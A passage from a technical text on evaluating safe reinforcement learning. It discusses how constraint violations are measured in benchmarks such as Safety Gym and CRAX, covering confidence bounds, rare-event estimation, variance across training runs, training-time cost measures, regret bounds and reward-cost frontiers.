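Nor can this reward replace the violation rate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, changed several Safety Gym tasks so that any violation ends the episode at once. The ordinary total reward is then, in effect, the reward before the first violation. As with the earlier cost that counted only the first unsafe step, the mean episodic cost equals the violation rate. They tested the trained policies on 500 random episodes, with these results for two of the robots:

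| Method | Point: reward | Point: violation rate | Doggo: reward | Doggo: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, which ignores cost | 12.6 | 75.3% | 17.0 | 90.8% |
| WCSAC, which limits a CVaR | 7.8 | 5.5% | 1.1 | 1.3% |
| Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 7.0 | 22.0% |
| DEA-RRL (the paper's own method) | 14.1 | 3.5% | 7.0 | 4.8% |

SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm without a constraint, and the last two methods switch to a backup policy when they predict danger. On the Doggo task, SAC has by far the highest reward of the four because it earns a great deal before a violation, but nine in ten of its episodes end in one. Recovery RL and DEA-RRL earn the same reward on that task and differ only in their violation rates.

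Readers also need to check what a paper means by "cost". *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the constraint violation rate against cost, but defines cost as the quantity that the agents minimise to complete the task. Safety is a separate condition on the state, such as not colliding with a wall. The paper's overall score adds the task cost and a collision penalty together, so an agent could improve it by working faster while colliding just as often. The separate plots of the two quantities are therefore more useful than the overall score.

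### The share of tasks passed

Benchmarks with many tasks often reduce each one to a pass or a fail. Tomilin and colleagues report the percentage of eight tasks on which a method's mean cost, averaged over ten training runs, is below 25. At the middle level of difficulty, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier (PPOPID) passes 50% and PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty weight of 1, passes 38%. The two methods look similar until one reads the costs:

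| Task, middle level | PPOPID | PPOCost |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.3 | 50.2 |
| Reacher Reach | 26.1 | 51.4 |
| Walker Pathway | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| Spider Lift | 14.7 | 56.7 |
| Point Push | 25.2 | 333.0 |
| Point Circle | 26.5 | 9.3 |
| Humanoid Height | 5.4 | 33.8 |
| Tasks passed | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

PPOPID exceeds the limit of 25 on four of the eight tasks, by 0.2 to 1.5, and PPOCost exceeds it on five, by 8.8 to 308. With a limit of 27, PPOPID would pass all eight tasks and PPOCost would still pass three.

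The percentage of tasks passed is most sensitive to small differences in cost for methods that control the cost well. A Lagrangian method steers the cost towards the limit of 25, so many of its final costs lie close to it. PPOPID passes the easiest level of Point Goal with a cost of 24.9 and fails the middle level with 25.3. It passes all eight tasks on the easiest level, but the fall from 100% to 50% on harder tasks doesn't mean that it loses control of the cost there.

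A pass can also mean very little. Unconstrained PPO passes two of the eight easiest tasks because the cost limit doesn't bind there. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk forward without letting its restricted feet touch the floor, PPO-Lagrangian passes with a cost of 1.4 but a reward of 0.0. A report that gives the percentage of tasks passed should therefore include at least the individual costs, and preferably PPO's costs as well.

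### How much a test of one policy can establish

So far we have ignored the difference between the measured mean and the true mean, which has two sources. Episodes of the same policy differ because the layout and the policy's actions are random, so finding out whether a particular policy is safe requires more episodes of it. Training runs also differ, because the same method produces a different policy with another random seed. Judging whether a method reliably produces safe policies therefore takes more training runs.

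For a single policy, the usual tool is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. This is the measured mean plus a margin large enough that the bound would fall below the true mean in at most 5% of repeated tests.

Consider a test of n = 128 episodes in Safety Gym, where an episodic cost lies between 0 and 1,000. Let the sample have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation s of 30. Write R for the range of 1,000 and δ for the permitted error of 0.05. Three standard formulas give very different margins:

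| Method | Margin | Value | Upper bound | Episodes needed to show a mean below 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.645 · s/√n | 4.4 | 24.4 | about 100 |
| Empirical Bernstein | s · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) | 75 | 95 | about 2,500 |
| Hoeffding | R · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 108 | 128 | about 60,000 |

The last column assumes that the mean and standard deviation stay at 20 and 30 in the longer test.

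All three methods assume that the episodes are independent and come from the same conditions. Running each of ten fixed layouts many times would break this assumption if the aim was to learn about all layouts. Hoeffding's inequality further assumes only that costs lie between 0 and 1,000. Because it doesn't use the measured spread, it has to allow for the worst distribution in that range, in which the policy either avoids hazards completely or spends the entire time in them in each episode.

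The first term of the empirical Bernstein bound, 7.2 here, shrinks with the standard deviation. The second, 67.8, depends only on the range and the number of episodes. It allows for extreme episodes that the sample may have missed, and at 128 episodes it makes up nine tenths of the margin. But it falls in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, which is why this bound becomes clearly tighter than Hoeffding's in tests with many episodes.

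The normal approximation assumes that the average of 128 costs roughly follows a bell curve around the true mean. This is a good assumption when no single episode can move the average much, but it fails for policies whose costs are nearly always low and very occasionally enormous. For example, a policy might have a cost of 10 in 98.4% of its episodes and 1,000 in the rest, perhaps because the robot sometimes gets stuck in a hazard. Its true mean is 25.8, which is above the limit. In about 13% of tests with 128 episodes, however, every cost will be 10, so the standard deviation is zero and the normal approximation gives an upper bound of exactly 10. The bound is therefore below the true mean in at least 13% of tests, although its nominal error rate is 5%. The empirical Bernstein bound for the same sample is 78, which is correct but too high to be useful.

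With 128 episodes, neither of the cautious bounds can show that a policy meets a limit of 25. Even if every episode had a cost of zero, the upper bounds would be 68 and 108. The normal approximation is probably adequate for comparing methods in a benchmark if the paper also gives the highest episodic cost. It is a weak basis for a safety claim because it assumes that rare disasters don't matter, and safety claims are usually about rare disasters.

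The two cautious bounds also require a known range for the total cost. On some CRAX tasks, several hazards can add to the cost of a single step, so the largest possible total may be far greater than the number of steps. An evaluator has to work out this maximum for each task before using either bound.

Even where the normal approximation holds, its margin of 4.4 is large enough that a policy can meet the limit of 25 and still fail the test. With a true mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 30, a policy has only about a 65% chance of a measured mean below 25 over 128 episodes. If eight policies on eight tasks all had this mean and standard deviation, the chance that all eight would pass is about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets the limit, the evaluator needs a measured mean of 20.6 or less. One practical solution is to train with a limit of 20 and test against 25, though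 this reduces reward somewhat.

### Violations too rare to see

A violation rate is easier to bound than a mean cost, because each episode contributes only a yes or a no. If the true rate is p, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
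|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The bound assumes only that episodes are independent and run under the same conditions, so it holds for any cost distribution. A test of 128 episodes without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of 2.3%, and at that rate a robot that runs 100 episodes a day breaks the rule about twice a day. A violation during the test increases the number of episodes needed. With one violation, it takes about 4,740 episodes to show a rate below 0.1%.

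When Zhang and colleagues added their backup policy to an SAC agent trained without regard to cost, the combination had a violation rate of 0 on the Point task and 0.002 on the Doggo task. A rate of 0.002 corresponds to one violation in 500 episodes. The upper bound on the true rate is about 0.9% for one violation in 500 episodes and 0.6% for none. The two results are practically indistinguishable, and neither means that violations are impossible.

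For very rare violations, running ordinary episodes becomes wasteful, since nearly all of them show nothing. Multilevel splitting is a standard remedy. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones and estimates the probability of each. For the wheeled robot, let the rare event be an episode with at least 200 steps in hazards. With invented results, the method goes as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses intermediate levels, here episodic costs of 50 and 120.
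2. The simulator runs 1,000 ordinary episodes. Whenever an episode's cost first reaches 50, the evaluator saves the complete state of the simulation, including the cost so far and the steps remaining. This happens in 100 episodes, or 10%.
3. The simulator starts 1,000 new continuations from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random numbers. Of these, 100 reach a cost of 120, again 10%, and the evaluator saves their states in turn.
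4. The simulator starts another 1,000 continuations from the second set of states. This time 100 reach a cost of 200.
5. The evaluator multiplies the three shares. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The multiplication is valid because the cost never falls during an episode, so it can't reach 200 without first passing 50 and 120. In 3,000 ordinary episodes, the evaluator would expect to see the event only three times, and the estimate would have a typical error of 58%. Under ideal conditions, splitting reduces this error to about 16% with the same number of runs. Ordinary testing would need about 37,000 episodes to match that.

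Continuations from the same saved state share a layout and a history, so they are less informative than independent episodes. They also need a source of randomness to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues let their backup policy take its average action instead of a random one, so in a deterministic simulator all copies that start during an intervention would behave identically until the intervention ended. Most seriously, splitting finds only the failures that develop from the states it has saved. If disasters come from one layout in 10,000, the first 1,000 episodes will probably not include it, and restarting from states saved in those episodes will not reveal it.

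Importance sampling addresses this last problem by testing difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur, then weighting the results to correct for this. Each result's weight is the condition's natural frequency divided by its frequency in the test. If 1% of layouts are naturally crowded but half of the test layouts are, each crowded episode has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. With 50 violations in 1,000 crowded episodes and none in 1,000 ordinary ones, the estimated violation rate is 50 × 0.02/2,000 = 0.05%.

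The ordinary layouts undo most of this apparent gain, because a thousand of them without a violation still leave an upper bound of 0.3%, six times the estimate. Importance sampling is only as good as the evaluator's knowledge of where failures occur. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a learning algorithm to find the dangerous conditions. It trains the surrounding traffic to create critical situations for the vehicle under test, then corrects the results for how unlikely those situations are. Zhang and colleagues borrowed a related idea from that work when they kept only the last 100 steps before each violation in their training data.

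### Differences between training runs

Evaluation episodes describe only the policy being tested, however many are run. Training again with the same method may produce a much better or worse policy. Tomilin and colleagues measured this variation by training eight methods, including unconstrained PPO, 20 times each on eight tasks at the easiest level, for a total of 1,280 training runs of 500 million steps each. For each number of runs, they calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of the mean. The study's figures below are averaged over methods. For comparison, the last column gives the chance of missing a fault that affects one run in ten.

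| Training runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, as a share of the mean | Chance that no run shows the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 40% | 73% |
| 5 | 22% | 59% |
| 10 | from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest | 35% |
| 20 | still about 30% on the hardest tasks | 12% |

The half-width shrinks quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and the benchmark's main results use ten. With two runs on Spider Lift, it was 382% of the mean, which is too wide to be useful. With ten runs on Point Goal and Point Circle, it was about 5%.

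These percentages combine reward and cost, so they don't give the uncertainty of the cost alone. As a rough guide, if costs varied as much as the combined figure, a method with five runs would need a mean cost below about 20.5 for its whole interval to lie under the limit of 25. Many published costs are closer to the limit than that. Ray and colleagues used three runs per task for all their Safety Gym results.

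A small number of runs can also make a result look more precise than it is. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from 20, because the first three runs happened to agree more closely than the next 17. The experimenters could not have detected this from the first three results, since a confidence interval's width depends on the spread of the runs already done. Three runs with costs of 14, 15 and 16 give a 95% interval of about 12.5 to 17.5, even if the next run would have a cost of 100.

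The benchmark's tables seem to contain an example. In the main results, PPOSauté has a mean cost of 244.3 over ten runs on the easiest level of Point Push. In a separate experiment on the method's settings, three runs with the same listed settings and number of steps have a mean cost of 48.4. An unrecorded difference between the experiments could explain part of this gap, but a reader who saw only the second table would think the method about five times safer than the first table suggests.

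Averaging over runs can also hide violations, even when each policy's cost is estimated perfectly. If nine runs end with a cost of 15 and one with a cost of 100, the average is 23.5, so the method passes a limit of 25 even though one policy has four times the allowed cost. The method also passes if nine runs end at 25.5 and one at 15, because the average is 24.45, even though nine of the ten policies are over the limit.

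In the first case a confidence interval gives some warning, since it runs from about 4 to 43. The normalised violation also shows the problem if the evaluator calculates it for each run before averaging, as Ray and colleagues do. The average excess is then 75/10 = 7.5, whereas a calculation from the average cost of 23.5 would give zero. But the clearest remedy is to report how many runs met the limit, together with the result of the worst run. A robot runs a single policy, so the evaluator needs to know how likely training is to produce a bad one. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that probability. Even if all ten meet the limit, up to 26% of future runs could fail, at 95% confidence. With one failure in ten, the upper bound is 39%.

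Evaluators sometimes pool all test episodes from all runs as though they were independent, which makes the uncertainty look far smaller. With m runs and n episodes per run, the squared standard error of the overall mean cost is

s_run²/m + s_episode²/(m·n),

where s_run is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean costs and s_episode that of the episodes of one policy. With ten runs, 128 episodes each, s_run = 10 and s_episode = 30, the standard error is 3.3. Treating the 1,280 episodes as independent would give 0.9. Doubling the number of episodes per run reduces the true figure only from 3.3 to 3.2, while doubling the number of runs reduces it to 2.3.

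The value of n is unclear for CRAX, which describes 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy in its main text but states in its appendix that the reported rewards and costs come from episodes collected during training. Differences between runs would matter more than this uncertainty unless the runs were very similar.

An engineer who needs only one robot controller may train ten policies and keep the one with the lowest measured cost. That measurement tends to underestimate the policy's true cost, because the selection favours policies whose test results were low by chance. If all ten policies had a true mean cost of 27 and each test had 128 episodes with a standard deviation of 30, the lowest of the ten measured means would typically be about 23, and the engineer would choose a policy that seems to meet the limit but doesn't. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this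 bias.

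## Measuring violations during training

Testing a trained policy doesn't measure the harm it caused while learning. This usually doesn't matter if a robot learned in a simulator, where the hazards were simulated, but on a factory floor every unsafe step put people or machines at risk. In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world because complex systems and human interactions with AI would be hard to simulate. Their examples of possible harms include robots injuring people, controllers damaging power grids and recommender systems showing users harmful content.

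Some harm is hard to avoid in such training. Ray and colleagues point out that a standard method with neither a model of the environment nor a store of past experience must repeatedly encounter unsafe events to learn about them. A training run in CRAX lasts 500 million steps, and each step of its humanoid covers 0.015 seconds, so a physical humanoid would need about 87 days of continuous movement to gain the same experience. Real robots are unlikely to be trained that way. The violations in these benchmarks are mainly useful for comparing methods that might later learn on real machines, and it is uncertain how well the ranking would carry over.

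### Cost rate

The cost rate ρ divides all the cost that an agent incurs during training by the number of steps it takes:

ρ = total cost during training / total environment steps.

If the limit d is 25 and episodes last 1,000 steps, the average training episode meets the limit when the cost rate ρ is at most 0.025. For episodes of other lengths, ρ times the average length must be at most d. The wheeled robots in Safety Gym train for 10 million steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 allows 250,000 unsafe steps over the whole run.

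Ray and colleagues, who proposed the cost rate for Safety Gym, call their choice "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. They argue that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, so a measure should include all costs and not only those above the limit. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable. They also want the measure to cover everything the agent did, and separate test episodes would leave out part of its experience.

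The argument for counting all costs seems to conflict with their earlier argument for constraints, that reducing cost below the limit brings no meaningful benefit. If so, a training run with a steady episodic cost of 10 is no safer than one with a cost of 20 when both are below the limit, although its cost rate is half as high. Both positions can hold if the limit describes an acceptable risk for the finished robot, while harm during training is a separate loss that should be as small as possible. A designer has to decide which view fits the case.

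Comparing cost rates between runs of different lengths can also mislead, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, because a long run can average away early harm. Suppose a robot has an episodic cost of 100 for its first million steps and 20 from then on. If training stops after 10 million steps, the cost rate is 0.028, which is over the limit. If training continues to 100 million steps, the cost rate falls to 0.021, which is under the limit, even though the first million steps were just as dangerous.

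They also admit that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a run with a constant cost, even though the first is clearly less desirable.

In their own results over the 18 Safety Gym tasks, the cost rate was 0.245 times that of unconstrained PPO for PPO-Lagrangian, 0.265 times for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.646 times for CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly smaller violation than PPO-Lagrangian at the end of training but a slightly higher cost rate, so the order of the two depends on the measure. With three runs per task, neither difference means much. The ratios also don't show whether training stayed within the limit, because a ratio of 0.245 corresponds to a cost rate below 0.025 only on tasks where unconstrained PPO's rate is below about 0.1.

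### Cumulative violation

Tomilin and colleagues measure only the excess over the limit. Let C(t) be the average episodic cost of the policy after t training steps, and let training run from step T₀ to step T₁. The cumulative violation is then

1/(d·(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(0, C(t) − d) dt, with the integral taken from T₀ to T₁.

The integral adds up the excess over all of training. Dividing it by the length of training gives the average excess, and dividing by d expresses this as a share of the limit. A value of 0.5 means the excess, averaged over training, was half the limit. A policy below the limit contributes zero, so safe periods do not offset unsafe ones.

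The following runs all have a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Training run | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode costs 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Policies alternate: one costs 0 in every episode, the next 50 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Every policy costs 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the rest | 0.025 | 0 |
| Every episode costs 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two runs have the same cost rate but different cumulative violations. In the second run, the policy exceeds the limit by 25 half of the time, so the average excess is 12.5, or half the limit. The third run has the same number of bad episodes as the second, but its cumulative violation is zero because C(t) is already an average over episodes. The measure therefore captures variation in cost between policies but not between episodes of the same policy. It also does not distinguish a robot that never enters a hazard,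 as in the last row, from one that always uses its full allowance.

An evaluator who rarely measures C(t) may miss short spikes. As with the normalised violation, the evaluator must also calculate the cumulative violation for each training run before averaging, because averaging the cost curves first can hide violations. For example, if two runs swing between 0 and 50 at opposite times, their average cost curve is flat at 25 and its cumulative violation is zero.

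Tomilin and colleagues calculated the measure for four methods on the easiest level of their eight tasks, with ten runs each. They also calculated reward efficiency, the average reward over training divided by the best final reward any constrained method reached on the task. A method that learns a good policy early therefore has high efficiency. P3O had the highest mean efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPOPID, the version with a PID-controlled multiplier.

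P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks. All methods tied at zero on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, where the limit doesn't bind, and another method had the highest on Point Circle. In the CRAX version of P3O, the penalty grows as violations continue, so a weak penalty early in training may explain both its fast learning and its high cumulative violation.

Final scores can miss violations that happen during training. On the humanoid speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O all ended within the limit but exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess was more than the limit itself, which was 25. Only FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout, but it barely learned the task, and a humanoid that makes little progress has few chances to break a speed limit. On Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods had noticeable violations. Tomilin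 and colleagues attribute these to the agent having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

The comparison between the two Lagrangian methods is probably the most useful one for training on physical systems. As its designers intended, PPOPID had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method had any violations, although their final results are similar.

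### Consecutive unsafe steps

A robot that clips the edges of 20 hazards and a robot that sits in one hazard for 20 steps have the same episodic cost, so neither of the measures above distinguishes them. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) for this purpose. The calculation has three stages:

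1. For each episode, the evaluator finds the longest unbroken series of steps with a cost and divides its length by the length of the episode.
2. For each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, the evaluator keeps only the highest of these values.
3. The evaluator divides training into thirds and, for each third, averages the values of the worst tenth of rollouts.

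If every episode has 1,000 steps and 20 of them are unsafe, the EMCC is 0.001 when no two unsafe steps are consecutive and 0.02 when all 20 are. The episodic cost is 20 and the cost rate is 0.02 in both cases.

Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation does more harm than a few short ones, and that brief contact with the edge of a danger zone also teaches the agent where the edge is. The first claim holds for an overheating motor, which can cool between short overloads. It fails for collisions, where 20 separate contacts can do more damage than leaning against a wall for 20 steps, because each new impact could break something.

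They tested CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and three SAC-based methods, with three runs each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and four levels of Circle2D, a small task they designed. In Circle2D, an agent has 50 steps to get as close as possible to the centre of a round danger zone. A corridor on the far side lets it approach without cost, and the harder levels add dead ends that look promising from nearby. The cost limit is 5.

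On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, the SAC method that limits a CVaR, had the same cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which means that in the worst tenth of rollouts the longest violation lasted about 10 of the 50 steps for CPO and 25 for WCSAC. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. WCSAC's trained policy was safer, however, with an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's was 8.3, above the limit.

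An agent that no longer avoids danger can also have a low EMCC. On the second-hardest level, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the five methods in the last third of training, 0.18, but the highest cost rate over training, 0.21. It had learned to drive straight through the danger zone, incurring a cost on 9 steps per episode, which gives an EMCC of 9/50, or 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading the EMCC together with the cost curve.

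The maximum also depends on how many episodes each rollout contains. In these experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per rollout, while the SAC methods collected only one. Suppose that 1% of episodes contain a violation lasting half the episode and the rest contain none. For the same behaviour, the EMCC is 0.05 with one episode per rollout but 0.48 with ten, because nearly a tenth of the ten-episode rollouts include a violation.

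This bias works against CPO, so it can't explain CPO's better score on the hardest level. But it weakens another of the paper's comparisons. Early in training on a task with a one-legged hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episodic cost than a SAC method but a higher EMCC, 0.85 against 0.76. Eckel and colleagues attribute this to falls that cut TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes short, which the EMCC corrects for by dividing by episode length. That is plausible, but the larger rollouts would also shift the results in that direction. A fair comparison would use the same number of episodes per rollout for every method.

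### Violation regret and offsetting

In reinforcement learning theory, regret is the total amount by which an agent falls short of a standard over the whole of training. Violation regret applies the idea to a cost limit. If the agent uses policy π_k in episode k, there are two ways to add up the violations over K episodes:

signed sum = Σ (C(π_k) − d)

strong violation = Σ max(0, C(π_k) − d).

Theorists usually try to prove that such a sum grows more slowly than K, so that the average per episode shrinks towards zero. If the strong violation grows this slowly, the share of episodes with a policy over the limit by any fixed amount must also shrink towards zero. Slow growth in the signed sum does not guarantee this. For example, if the limit is 25 and successive policies alternate between costs of 0 and 50, the signed sum returns to zero after every second episode, while the strong violation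 reaches 125,000 after 10,000 episodes and keeps growing at the same rate.

The practical measures split the same way. With episodes of equal length, the cost rate is within its limit exactly when the signed sum of the actual excesses is zero or less. Cumulative violation is the strong violation divided by K and by d.

Signed sums are popular partly because the Lagrangian method makes them easy to bound. Since the multiplier adds up k(C − d) and never falls below zero, one that starts at zero is always at least k times the signed sum so far, which means that

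signed sum ≤ λ/k.

In the three-batch example from the background section, the excesses of 40, 20 and −10 add up to 50, which equals the final multiplier of 0.50 divided by the step size of 0.01. Any proof that the multiplier stays bounded therefore also limits the signed sum, however much the excess varies between policies. The strong violation, which leaves out the −10, is 60.

In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), the ordinary Lagrangian algorithm could keep violating the constraint at an undiminished rate, even though theory guarantees a small signed sum of violations. Versions with a stabilising term did not. The paper adds that violations are offset in that sum only if reward and constraint conflict, since the constraint is otherwise easy to satisfy.

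Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on their step-wise violation, in which not even two steps of the same episode can offset each other. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, the violation of their algorithm is at most of the order of

√(S·T) + S²·A·H²,

up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, a fixed cost for each state that the agent observes with random noise, and a starting state from which some policy can avoid all unsafe states with certainty.

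The algorithm treats every state as safe until its observations indicate otherwise. It records which states have followed each action, and avoids actions that have led towards states it now considers unsafe. The first term of the bound comes from uncertainty about the states' costs. The second comes from actions leading to states they have not led to before. This can happen at most S²AH times, and each time can cause violations in no more than one episode of H steps.

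The bound is uninformative for short training runs. For a small grid with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps per episode, the second term is 100 million. Since each step can add at most 1, the bound is no better than assuming the maximum violation at every step until training has passed 100 million steps, or 2 million episodes. But the bound's growth with T is as slow as it can be in general. Xiong and colleagues also show that any algorithm that reliably learns to earn reward must, in some environment, incur a violation of the order of √(S·T), so an agent that starts with no knowledge of the dangers cannot avoid them all.

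### Whether the last policy satisfies the constraint

The robot normally keeps the final policy from training. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that most guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply instead to a mixture of all the policies from training. To use the mixture, an engineer would have to store every policy and pick one at random. The constraint then holds on average over the random choice, but the chosen policy may violate it badly.

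Suppose the robot has two routes to its goal. The direct route, through the hazards, earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, and the detour earns 6 at no cost. With a cost limit of 25, the best policy chooses each route half of the time and earns 8 on average. With a multiplier λ, the direct route is worth 10 − 50λ and the detour 6, so the two are equal only when λ is 0.08. Below that value, the best response is always to take the direct route, and above it, always to take the detour. As the multiplier moves up and down around 0.08, the policy's cost jumps between 50 and 0. The averages over training can therefore match the best policy's reward of 8 and cost of 25, even though no single policy during training does.

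A common remedy is regularisation, which adds a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the reward. The policy then shifts gradually from one route to the other. With a bonus weight of 1, it takes the direct route 62% of the time at λ = 0.07, 50% at 0.08 and 38% at 0.09, so the average cost falls smoothly from 31 through 25 to 19 and the process can settle. Many methods also let the multiplier decay slightly at each update, so that old excesses lose their influence. This decay damps the swings but leaves the cost slightly above the limit. If the decay per update is kτλ, the multiplier stops changing only when C − d = τλ.

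With this approach, Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within a chosen error ε of both the best reward and the limit. The number of policy updates grows as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. Under an earlier guarantee, the number grows as 1/ε^10, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. Most other results assume that training episodes can start in every possible state, which for the wheeled robot would include the middle of a hazard. The new proof doesn't need this assumption. It covers small problems with a finite list of states, and larger ones if the policy is a simple function of suitable features.

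*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to agents that must explore an unknown environment. For finite problems, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε^6, compared with 1/ε^14 for the closest earlier method. The proof also covers some problems with very many states, if suitable features describe them well. It relies on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy whose costs are strictly below every limit. This rules out a limit of zero, because no policy can have a negative cost.

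A guarantee for the last policy does not limit the harm done earlier in training. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) addresses both the last policy and the earlier harm. Its algorithm trains against a limit stricter than the real one, by a margin that shrinks as training proceeds. After enough episodes, the strong violation grows only logarithmically. In exchange, the algorithm learns more slowly, and its total loss of reward over T episodes may grow as T^(5/6). Leaving constants aside, that is an average loss of 0.1 per episode after one million episodes and 0.05 after 64 million.

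None of these proofs covers a humanoid with a neural-network policy, so engineers still have to test the policy they intend to use. Saving several policies from late in training and testing each one would help. If some exceed the cost limit and others don't, a final policy that stays within it may do so only because of when training happened to stop.

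## Weighing reward against violation

Constraint violations alone are not enough to rank two policies, because a robot that stands still avoids every hazard but achieves nothing. Researchers account for reward in several ways, and which method comes out best often depends on the way they choose.

### The reward-cost frontier

For every cost limit d there is a highest reward that a policy within the limit can earn:

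R*(d) = max J(π) over all policies π with C(π) ≤ d.

The curve of R* against d is the reward-cost frontier. It never falls as d rises, because a looser limit rules out fewer policies. In the last section's example, the robot's direct route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, and its detour has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The robot's frontier starts at 6, rises in a straight line to 10 at d = 50, and is flat after that.

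The straight line comes from mixing two policies. If the robot chooses at random before each episode and takes the direct route a share q of the time, its average cost is 50q and its average reward is 6 + 4q. The same argument works for any two policies. Suppose the best policy for a limit of 10 earns 20 and the best for a limit of 30 earns 28. Using each in half of the episodes gives an average cost of at most 20 and a reward of 24, so R*(20) is at least 24. The frontier therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. This makes it concave, so each extra unit of allowed cost adds at most as much reward as the unit before.

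This holds because the constraint limits an average. If the designer instead limits the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 25, the robot can take the direct route in only 5% of episodes, and its best reward is 6.2 instead of 8. As that limit rises towards 50, the best reward rises only to 6.4. At 50, the robot can always take the direct route, so the best reward jumps to 10 and the frontier is not concave.

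### The multiplier as a price

The correct Lagrange multiplier for a limit d is the slope of the frontier at d. To see why, suppose that a policy π has a cost of exactly d and maximises J − λC. A policy with some other cost d′ can then earn at most

J(π) + λ(d′ − d),

since otherwise it would have the higher value of J − λC. As a function of d′, this is a straight line with slope λ that touches the frontier at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Where the frontier is smooth, only the tangent does that.

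A multiplier of 0.4 therefore means that allowing one more unit of cost would raise the reward by about 0.4, and allowing one unit less would lower it by about the same amount. For the two routes, the slope is 4/50 = 0.08, the multiplier at which they were equally attractive. A designer can use the multiplier to check a limit. If it settles at 0.4 but the designer would accept another step in a hazard for a reward of 0.1, the limit is stricter than the designer wants.

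### Measured frontiers

Nobody can calculate the frontier for a robot with a neural-network policy, but training with many fixed multipliers gives an estimate. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did this for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with hazards to navigate and four with speed limits. They trained with 25 multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and plotted the average reward and cost over the last 5% of training.

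The slope differed between tasks and along each task's curve. Tightening the limit slightly loses a lot of reward where the curve is steep and hardly any where it is flat. Testing a method at one limit therefore covers only part of the problem, and Spoor and colleagues recommend using a set of limits for each task. Their curves probably lie somewhat below the true frontiers, because each point is only the best that one training algorithm could find.

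Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit instead of the multiplier, training PPO-Lagrangian on the CRAX tasks with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. On every task, its cost adapted to the limit. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than loosening it to 35 increased it, as expected from a concave frontier.

Some of that loss may come from the training method, because strict limits also make Lagrangian training harder. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) replaced Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 with zero and found that Lagrangian methods no longer earned a reasonable reward, which it attributed to unstable training. The update rule gives a reason to expect trouble, because with d = 0 the excess can never be negative and the multiplier can only rise. The paper's own method earned far more reward at very low cost, which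 suggests that much of the loss was avoidable.

### Limits that do not bind

Where the frontier is flat, the limit doesn't bind and the correct multiplier is zero. Ray and colleagues included agents trained for reward alone partly to show that their tasks were not "trivially" safe, with such agents meeting the limit anyway.

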